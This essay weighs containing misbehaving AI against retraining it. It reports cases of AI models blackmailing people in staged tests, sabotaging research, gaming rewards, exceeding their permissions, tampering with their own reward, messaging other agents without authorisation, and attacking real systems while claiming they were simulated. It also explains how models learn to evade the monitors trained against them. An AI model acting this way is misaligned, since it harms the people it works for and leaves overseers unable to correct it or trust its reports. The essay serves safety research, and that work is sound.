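Buck Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He still thought it "robustly good" to stop early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and said anyone who wanted to ignore that risk bore the burden of proof. He added that control research includes getting useful work out of a scheming model, although Redwood Research had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler. But he does not count getting good research out of a model that isn't scheming as a control problem, and Wentworth's main worry is about that kind of model.

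About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but never debated it. He expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth was content to leave the disagreement unresolved, since "not every debate is worth having".

His other comments give some of his reasons. Models might not scheme by default, or might fail at it because they don't cooperate with one another. The decisive systems might arrive before there are large numbers of brilliant AI agents to worry about. Reading the chain of thought might also still be enough to catch scheming, though Pachocki's warning about chain-of-thought monitoring makes that seem less likely. His warning makes it harder to assume that scheming would be easy to fix, though it doesn't show that models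 will scheme.

### Whether today's training methods carry over

Wentworth's argument doesn't support retraining current models either. He thinks most work on aligning today's systems is unlikely to carry over "even across fairly minor changes in AI", let alone to superintelligence. He imagines, for example, a future model whose written reasoning has grown to resemble the records of an entire simulated society. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, and spot checks would reveal little without the context. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the whole were well aligned. He compares the society to a charity that constantly talks about reducing poverty but often has quite different effects.

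He says in the comments that this criticism is aimed at much of current alignment work more than at control in particular. He wants a much deeper understanding of the problem, comparable to electrical engineering, where the knowledge is good enough that companies can coordinate around it, regulators can write rules from it and ordinary engineers can use it without fooling themselves. By that standard, a developer who has trained blackmail out of today's agents has made them safer to use but may have learned very little about how to align a superintelligence.

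## The case for doing both, and what it assumes

Few people in this debate want only containment or only correction. Leike would keep low-overhead monitoring around a model he had worked to align, and Redwood Research expects that developers will eventually need models that don't scheme. Anyone who accepts both points will want to use the two together, so that a harmful act has to get past both.

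### Motivations and options

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling a model's motivations and controlling its options. He says a model goes rogue when it prefers the best it can hope to get by misbehaving to the best it can get by behaving. Correction changes what the model prefers, for example by making it more averse to lying, while containment removes bad options or makes them less likely to succeed. At Summit Bridge, training the model to dislike making threats would have been a way to control its motivations, and holding its emails for approval would have been a way to control its options.

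Carlsmith also counts rewards as a form of option control. A developer could promise a model something it values if it reports its own misaligned aims or another model's. The model would have to believe the promise, and the developer would have to know what the model values, which is difficult if the model is hiding its aims. Carlsmith is most hopeful about making such offers to weaker models, since a model that could take what it wanted would have less reason to accept.

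He advises developers to pursue both kinds of control "to the fullest degree you can". Training should make the model behave well even when it could probably get away with misbehaving, and the limits should hold even if its motives were as bad as possible.

In the previous essay in the series, Carlsmith explains why he would not rely on training alone. The developer wants the model to refuse a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but cannot test this directly without giving the model such an opportunity. Good behaviour in safe tests therefore has to carry over to the dangerous case the first time. Limiting the model's options reduces the number of dangerous cases it faces.

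Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has the same structure, with two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model by using AI to help people judge its outputs and by training it on a wider range of situations, especially those that cause failures. The second is to surround the model with monitoring, access controls and other measures that security teams use against an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues think the training could be enough in principle, but that "in practice there will remain some holes".

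### What a second layer adds

Some invented numbers show why two layers are attractive. Suppose an organisation gives its agents *N* risky tasks a year. Let *p* be the chance that an agent attempts something harmful during a task, and *m* the chance that containment misses the attempt. Then:

expected harms per year = *N* × *p* × *m*

With *N* = 10,000, *p* = 0.001 and *m* = 0.05, the agents make ten attempts a year and the safeguards miss 0.5 of them on average, or one harm every two years. If retraining cuts *p* tenfold, the average falls to 0.05 a year, or one harm every twenty years.

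That calculation assumes that *m* stays the same. Before the retraining, the safeguards caught 9.5 attempts a year and missed 0.5. Suppose that retraining removes nine attempts, all of which the safeguards would have caught. One attempt a year remains, and the safeguards miss it half the time, so *m* rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Expected harms are 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, the same as before. If the retraining also taught the model to hide every remaining attempt from the safeguards, expected harms would double to one a year.

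| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Safeguards catch | Safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Retraining removes easy and hard cases equally | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Retraining removes only cases the safeguards would catch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retraining also teaches the model to hide the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Retraining reduces harm only if it cuts *p* by a larger factor than it raises *m*. The organisation would struggle to tell from its own records whether it had. The safeguards catch about one attempt a year in the second row and about one every two years in the third. If attempts arise independently, the chance that they catch none in a given year is about 39% in the second row and 61% in the third. In both cases, the organisation would see a large fall in alarms and probably conclude that its agents had become much safer.

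The formula also treats *N* as fixed, although deployers may respond to safeguards by taking more risk. And it assumes that catching an attempt prevents the harm. Carlsmith points out that this depends on having something safe to do next, and gives the example of an AI system fighting a war. Its operators might notice it turning against them and still be able to freeze it, but doing so could let the enemy invade.

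### When layers fail together

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calculates how much the protection from combining techniques depends on whether they fail together. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is still 10%, so ten techniques are no safer than one.

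Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning a model and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. They left monitoring and other safeguards out of the comparison, but thought these were promising additions because they work so differently. That supports combining correction with containment instead of only adding more training methods. But the two may still fail together, because some of the weaknesses Dung and Mai list could affect both. For example, an organisation unwilling to accept slower or less capable agents for the sake of safety may skimp on both corrective training and safeguards.

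They also argue that a technique failing in different cases from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. With the invented numbers above, a safeguard that missed 20% of every kind of attempt would allow 0.2 harms a year after retraining, while the safeguard in the third row, which originally missed only 5%, would allow 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that retraining can remove the visible cases of misbehaviour and leave others. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Retraining it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers reduced its misbehaviour on the standard questions almost to zero. But when the researchers added a prompt that resembled the original coding data, the model still misbehaved on two of the eight questions, though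 with low probability. The experiment didn't include any safeguards, so it provides no direct evidence about *m*. But a deployer might design a monitor around the same standard situations that the developer used for retraining, and so look where the least misbehaviour is left.

### How each remedy helps the other

Containment helps developers learn what to correct. When misbehaviour appears somewhere it can do no damage, researchers can repeat the situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time until they find what triggers it. Carlsmith notes that researchers can't study people this way, because experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically limited. He also expects that as models become more capable, fewer situations will be safe enough for such tests unless containment improves too. A developer with good containment can therefore test its models in more demanding situations.

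Monitoring can also catch a fault during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February of that year, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that hadn't learned these habits, and changed the tasks before continuing.

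Correction also helps containment, because a better-behaved model attempts less misbehaviour and sets off fewer alarms for people to review. How much time this saves depends on the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 tasks, reviewers have 100 false alarms to check, and cutting real alarms from 9.5 to 0.95 hardly shortens the queue. Retraining would save more of their time if it also stopped the harmless but odd behaviour that sets off false alarms.

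A larger benefit may come from using well-aligned models as monitors, since people can't check everything an agent does. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report another model's misconduct. Carlsmith thinks using untrusted systems to monitor one another would become "extremely dicey" once they were far more capable than people. Containing such systems would depend on someone having already succeeded at correction.

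### Training a model against its monitor

Once a monitor can recognise misbehaviour, a developer may want to train the model by penalising it whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way that the monitor misses, and both earn the same reward. A developer trying to lower *p* could therefore raise *m* instead.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI provided experimental evidence for this worry in March 2025, when they penalised a model for cheating that a monitor found in its chain of thought. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to disguise its reasoning. For this reason, Shah and colleagues advised in April 2025 that developers may want to keep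 the monitor out of the training signal. Losing readable reasoning would be serious, because monitoring it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

Wong and colleagues tested the danger with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In the main experiment, it wrote computer programs and could get round the tests meant to check them. The researchers trained it ten times in each condition. Some monitors read the model's answers and others read its internal activity. A simple penalty for whatever they flagged helped little, and most runs still ended in cheating, even though the monitors had been accurate before training.

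To find out why, the researchers built artificial monitors that were given the right answer but reported the wrong one at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The versions that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% version, an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, compared with about 0.8 for cheating. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model that finds them can go on cheating without being penalised. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

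Some of the penalties did suppress cheating. One monitor, which the researchers had built from examples of the same kind of cheating, did so even in new training runs. But in those runs, the model's internal activity still changed in ways that made the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. A developer who measured only the amount of cheating would have counted this as a complete success. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but were also more likely to teach evasion.

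Wong and colleagues then used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies. Some of these monitors brought cheating back down to its level before training, so training against a monitor doesn't always fail. But the researchers knew what kind of cheating to expect and could measure it exactly, which developers often can't. They also trained the model without a chain of thought, so their results concern disguised answers and internal activity, not the disguised reasoning that Baker and colleagues found.

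*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, though it grants that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

### Checking a model and training it

A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept the finished model. Matt MacDermott explains how this differs from training against the monitor in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose each training method on a developer's list produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails is enough to make it pass.

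If the developer penalises the model for failing the test during training, the finished model will pass. MacDermott thinks the chance that it is aligned will probably still be about 10%, because the penalty will only have made the misalignment undetectable. Suppose the developer instead trains without the test, applies it at the end, discards any model that fails and tries another method. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones would pass, and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

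MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a phrase is a reasonable way to find a French speaker, but if a poster announces the phrase and the prize in advance, anyone can look up the answer.

Checking would require extra training, because only 18 of the 100 models would pass and the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one. It also requires some of the methods to work. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models were aligned, and those were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passed would have just a 2% chance of being aligned. If the developer added a second test as accurate as the original one, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about eight aligned models and one misaligned model of the 100 would pass both, which raises the chance of alignment to 90%.

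In practice the distinction is less clear. Developers look at the results of one test before deciding what to try next, so over many rounds they also select for models that pass. MacDermott accepts this, but says that in ordinary machine learning it causes much less trouble than training on the test directly.

Even a clean check changes which misaligned models remain. Of MacDermott's 100 models, 81 were misaligned in a way the test could detect and nine in a way it couldn't. About half of the models that passed were misaligned in the undetectable way. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes the same problem in training, using an example where 30% of possible models are aligned, 60% are schemers the monitor can catch, and 10% are schemers it can't. If training removes only the schemers the monitor can catch, the share of aligned models rises to 75%, but the share of undetectable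 schemers also rises, to 25%.

To stop the share of undetectable schemers from rising, training would have to teach something that generalises beyond the monitor. The odds of getting an aligned model rather than an undetectable schemer start at 3 to 1 (30% against 10%). Keeping undetectable schemers at 10% would require those odds to improve by a factor of at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3, to 9 to 1. The essay finds little evidence that training would generalise that well and advises against training in this example. One reader observes that restarting training whenever the monitor catches a schemer has the same effect on the proportions.

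A deployer therefore receives only models that have passed the developer's tests. If one of them is misaligned, a monitor that works like those tests will probably miss it too. A monitor that checks for different signs gives the deployer more protection, and the developer should keep that monitor out of training. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* also suggests measuring how well training carries over by building several dissimilar monitors, training against some and testing with the others. Good results would still not guarantee the same in untested situations.

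Developers have found it hard to keep monitoring and training apart. Anthropic says it modified a new monitor for its training tasks to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the error for a long time. OpenAI found a similar error in its own training but detected no substantial loss in how well monitors could read the affected models.

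Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the discovery, and saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave worrying aims out of their reasoning. If it had, the reviewer expected this to harm correction more than containment. A model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost earlier evidence that the model needed correcting.

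### A flawed reward can weaken both layers

Keeping monitors out of training would not be enough to make the layers independent. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The researchers didn't penalise anything in the models' reasoning. On average across the tasks, the models cheated in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A separate model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating.

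The cheating models mostly kept reasoning about the task as the instructions described it. Some wrote answers three times the length limit after reasoning about how to stay within it. In terms of the formula, a single mistake in the reward produced a high *p* and an *m* of about 0.82. Yan and Hewitt made their rewards wrong on purpose. Real mistakes are usually less extreme, but they are common because developers can't perfectly check every outcome of a complicated task.

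Google DeepMind's plan could create a similar link between the layers. Shah and colleagues would use AI-assisted judgement both to decide what to reward in training and to review suspicious behaviour afterwards. If reviewers using it mistook a certain kind of bad work for good work, the developer would reward that work in training and then overlook it in use.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model study the training records and describe what the reward seemed to favour, then added that description to the instructions during training. The models began to mention the real reward in their reasoning, and the monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't remove it, so its value depends on someone acting on what the monitor finds.

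The monitor in these experiments saw the reasoning but not the answers. A program that counted the words in each answer would have caught every violation of the word limit, however misleading the reasoning was. Bad code and biased judgements are harder to catch this way, because a developer with a perfect check for them could have used it as the reward in the first place.

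## Can developers find the source of the misbehaviour in training?

Yan and Hewitt knew what was wrong with their rewards because they had introduced the flaws deliberately. A developer usually starts with a model that does something nobody wanted, and the cause could be in any of several stages of training, among a huge number of examples and tasks.

In early 2026, OpenAI traced a harmless quirk to its source in training, and its search is a useful standard for harder cases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, making goblins about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. When the researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, the reward for sounding nerdy scored answers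 with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI used model-written answers as examples for later fine-tuning.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI had to suppress the habit with an instruction.

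Researchers can search ordinary answers for the word "goblin". They could not trace Claude's blackmail this way, because it had appeared only in staged tests.

### Blackmail in Claude 4

Anthropic's researchers started with three hypotheses about the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour.
2. The model had learned something bad from the rest of its training, such as the training that improves its abilities, and carried it over.
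3. The safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

They now think the third is largely responsible. The Summit Bridge agent had tools and nobody to talk to, unlike the assistant in most of Claude 4's safety training. On this account, the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It had most likely learned from science fiction how fictional AIs behave.

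In a different test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate for "Claude" was still quite high. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, so the model behaved worse when it played someone else. This also counts against the first hypothesis, because if safety training had taught sabotage, the model should have sabotaged the research more often as Claude. The result is weaker evidence about the second hypothesis, and it applies to blackmail only if blackmail and sabotage have the same cause.

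The researchers also tried to change what the model fell back on. They trained a pre-trained model on made-up stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them about blackmail, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had not been trained on the stories. Anthropic had finished pre-training both models before it published the blackmail study, so neither could have learned about the test during pre-training.

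In a third experiment, the researchers addressed the missing tools by adding tool descriptions to existing safety conversations. They also made the instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for these requests, the model's scores on the staged tests improved faster, by an amount that Anthropic calls small but significant. This fits the third hypothesis, but doesn't show that missing tools caused most of the gap.

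These experiments show what reduces blackmail, but they don't establish what caused it, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. To test the science-fiction explanation directly, a developer would have to pre-train a model without those stories and see whether it still made threats. Pre-training is the most laborious stage to repeat.

The case against the second hypothesis is the weakest. Anthropic argues that the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, and that even a model without the special preparation became better behaved during it. But the researchers ran that reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they had picked as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so the experiment couldn't show whether training in coding or mathematics makes behaviour worse.

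### Blackmail in Gemini

Google DeepMind traced the same behaviour in its own models to a different source. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, its researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of two Gemini models on Google's usual examples, with no reinforcement learning, and compared them with the finished models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat. The results were very similar, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to these traits. The researchers had not expected this and do not claim it applies to other companies' models.

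That left the fine-tuning examples. For *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a Google DeepMind team trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model. Training on answers written by a more capable Gemini model produced a model that blackmailed, while training on the answers in Olmo's own data produced one that largely didn't. The starting model and the prompts were the same both times, so the answers must have made the difference.

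Google DeepMind then narrowed the search by mixing the two sets of answers. Prompts that called for role-play made up only about 5–10% of the total, but using Gemini's answers for just those prompts was enough to produce the blackmail, and using Olmo's answers for them was enough to prevent it. The team concludes that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play.

This is better causal evidence than Anthropic has for Claude, because the researchers added and removed the suspected cause from the training data, and the blackmail appeared and disappeared with it. Gemini models trained on Olmo's answers noticed the chance to blackmail only slightly less often than the others, and were the least likely to take it when they noticed it. This counts against the possible objection that Olmo is too weak a model to notice the chance, and that its answers might have made Gemini miss it too.

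Knowing the source didn't make the problem easy to fix, though. When the team deleted the role-play examples without replacing them, the blackmail rate hardly changed, apparently because the remaining answers contained milder forms of the same behaviour. Several other small groups of answers also raised the rate, including one that made up less than 1% of the data.

Anthropic attributes the misbehaviour to something missing from the training, while Google DeepMind attributes it to something the training contained. Both may be right about their own models, since both describe a model playing a role. A deployer who switches suppliers therefore can't assume that the old supplier's explanation or fix applies to the new model.

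### Training that rewards cheating

Anthropic doubts that bad lessons from other training caused the blackmail, but it has good evidence that they can cause other misbehaviour. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's summary of a November 2025 experiment. Researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. An environment is a task and the software in which the model attempts it and is scored. When the model learned to cheat, it also started to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research.

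In another version, the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently, a model that has permission to take a shortcut does not learn from it to break rules in general.

The effect is less reliable in other experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat but showed only some wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without severe misbehaviour in a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. A model may therefore need some preparation, such as the hints in Anthropic's experiment, before cheating leads to worse behaviour.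 Anthropic's main runs also used only environments where cheating was possible, which is far from how developers normally train.

Anthropic described a more realistic test in August 2026. Its researchers trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated during training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The newly trained model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat.

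The researchers ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public Claude models. None misbehaved as much as the model did after the training. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported figures for one simulation, based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

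Because the researchers compared the same model before and after training in the flawed environments, they can be fairly confident that those environments caused the change. It is harder to tell how much such environments affected the models that Anthropic sells, since those were trained on a mix of flawed and sound ones. Opus 4.6 never carried out the simulated attack, although an early version was already in testing in January 2026, before Anthropic's big clean-up of its environments. Small amounts of flawed training may have little effect, or other training may counteract it. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its own incidents that summer but doesn't think they were the only cause.

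Causes are easier to find while training is still under way. When Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026, it could trace one of the model's bad habits, writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, to environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer.

By that spring, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that ran them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that ranged from openings for cheating to tasks that didn't work. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

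### OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI looked for similar causes by reviewing millions of records from training and evaluation, according to its technical report. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the model mainly responsible. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent's task required a change that its tools didn't allow, and it earned its reward by exceeding its permissions. In rare cases, agents had also learned to pass messages to one another without authorisation. The overall rate of these messages stayed roughly level during training, but the rate of serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

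OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Anthropic's account also describes broken or impossible tasks, and both companies now reward models for stopping when a task can't be done properly.

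Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the causal link is direct in the individual cases. The link between that behaviour and the attack is less certain, and OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed". The researchers knew what they were looking for and had adjusted their monitor to find it. They also had no model trained without the flawed tasks for comparison.

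There is experimental evidence about a related change in another OpenAI model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models come to follow the preferences of whatever is grading them. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewarded coding style A while OpenAI's leadership preferred style B. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Their measure was:

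grader gap = share of A answers when the grader prefers A − share of A answers when the grader prefers B

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both the grader and the leadership, and −100 for one that always follows the leadership. It tended to rise from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps that didn't involve the grader stayed closer to zero. In a separate test, the late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

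The paired copies show that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the effect is weaker, because it comes from successive versions of a single run. A check on other models gives this claim some support. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, although a second pair differed far less. If reinforcement learning does strengthen the effect, repairs are also harder to judge, because penalising a model for dishonesty might teach it only that the current grader dislikes dishonesty.

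### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had the least success finding the source of biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. In the most serious incident of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers examined its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series but found no single root cause.

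To measure how widespread the problem was, they first built 12 scenarios that tended to bring out biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Because Mythos 5 did better than most older models, a general tendency towards biased reasoning can't fully explain why its incident was the worst.

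The training records didn't show the source of the behaviour either. Mild forms, most often the model arguing that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes across five models. In Mythos 5, the share fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late. If training had consistently rewarded the behaviour, the share should have risen, as cheating did in OpenAI's runs. But a falling average can hide a few environments that do reward the behaviour, and it doesn't show how the behaviour arose before reinforcement learning began.

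The researchers also searched for the excuse that Mythos 5 had used. In about one training episode in 4,000, it did something reckless or dishonest and justified this by saying that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which had a fault that made the intended solution unavailable. That makes the tasks a plausible source of the misbehaviour, as does Mythos 5's unusually frequent use of the excuse early in training. But by the end of training, its rate on a set of such tasks was 0.14%, below the 0.21% for Opus 5, which later showed much less biased reasoning.

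In those training tasks the excuse was also true, because the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may lean towards that conclusion when unsure. This is plausible, but it would apply to every model trained this way, so it can't explain why Mythos 5 stood out.

A decision about the final stage of training provides a better clue. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early environments meant to teach the model appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting that. The other left them out and penalised the model for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls removing the environments a mistake.

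To check, the researchers went back to a midpoint in the training and continued it with a broader set of these environments. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning could have been less biased. It doesn't identify the source of the bias, because the bias was already present at the midpoint and had decreased even in the released version.

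Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before this investigation, so the lower rates in later models were a side effect of other changes. Correction can evidently work without anyone finding the cause, but a developer who doesn't know why a behaviour faded has little warning that it might return. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, averaged 2.4 on the same scenarios, and the score then went back up to 4 with Mythos 5.

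### What counts as a source, and who can check

The developers have reached different kinds of conclusions, with different degrees of certainty. Google DeepMind traced blackmail to a particular group of answers, but it used Olmo's prompts and didn't try the same swaps on Gemini's usual training data.

| Behaviour | Developer's explanation | Best causal evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in Claude 4 | Missing safety training | Filling the gap reduced misbehaviour | Little test of the effect of other training |
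| Blackmail in Gemini | Fine-tuning answers, especially role-play | Swapping the answers switched the behaviour on or off | Answers not swapped in Gemini's usual training data |
| Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking | Environments that reward cheating | The same model before and after training in 80 of them | Size of the effect in models on sale |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face attack | Several causes, including rewarded cheating | Cheating rose during training | No comparison model |
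| Biased reasoning in Mythos 5 | No single root cause | Extra alignment training reduced it | Origin unknown |

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and nearly all of it from companies investigating their own products. These companies have the training data, the saved versions of their models and the computing power to repeat part of a run, which outsiders generally lack. The AI Security Institute had to use different models and tasks when it repeated Anthropic's cheating experiment, so its weaker result may mean that the effect is fragile, or may be due to the different set-up.

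Outside investigators have begun to get more access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They examined what about 1,200 agents did and wrote during one week in July, but the account of how training had shaped those agents came from OpenAI's own records. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows broader access, at least on paper. For an initial eight weeks, investigators get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them.

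## How much misbehaviour does retraining remove?

A developer can measure whether new training reduces a behaviour by running the same tests before and after, even without knowing where the behaviour came from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic did this for several kinds of training, all aimed at the blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude 4. The tests were honeypot evaluations, staged situations that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. The main score averages the results of three of them, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

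Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these runs before the extra training. The 96% rate from 2025 is not comparable because it was for a different model, Claude Opus 4, in a single blackmail scenario.

### Refusals and reasons

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on situations like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

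They then changed the examples by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world or to be open about its uncertainty, and deleting those instructions before training. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but it was more likely to explain why. In one response, an agent that could falsify performance data sets out its obligations, objects that the comparison being made is unfair, and decides to complain through the proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses cut the misbehaviour rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

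The most efficient training material was conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to be able to affect more of the network without a person's approval, because attacks now outpace the approval process. Claude declines to name a new limit, says the decision belongs to the operations teams and the company's leadership, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on either set of near-copies.

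The advice format alone did little to reduce misbehaviour. When the researchers left out the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of its constitution, training lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% of runs to 19%. Two developers could therefore both truthfully tell a customer that they train on ethical advice, yet get very different results.

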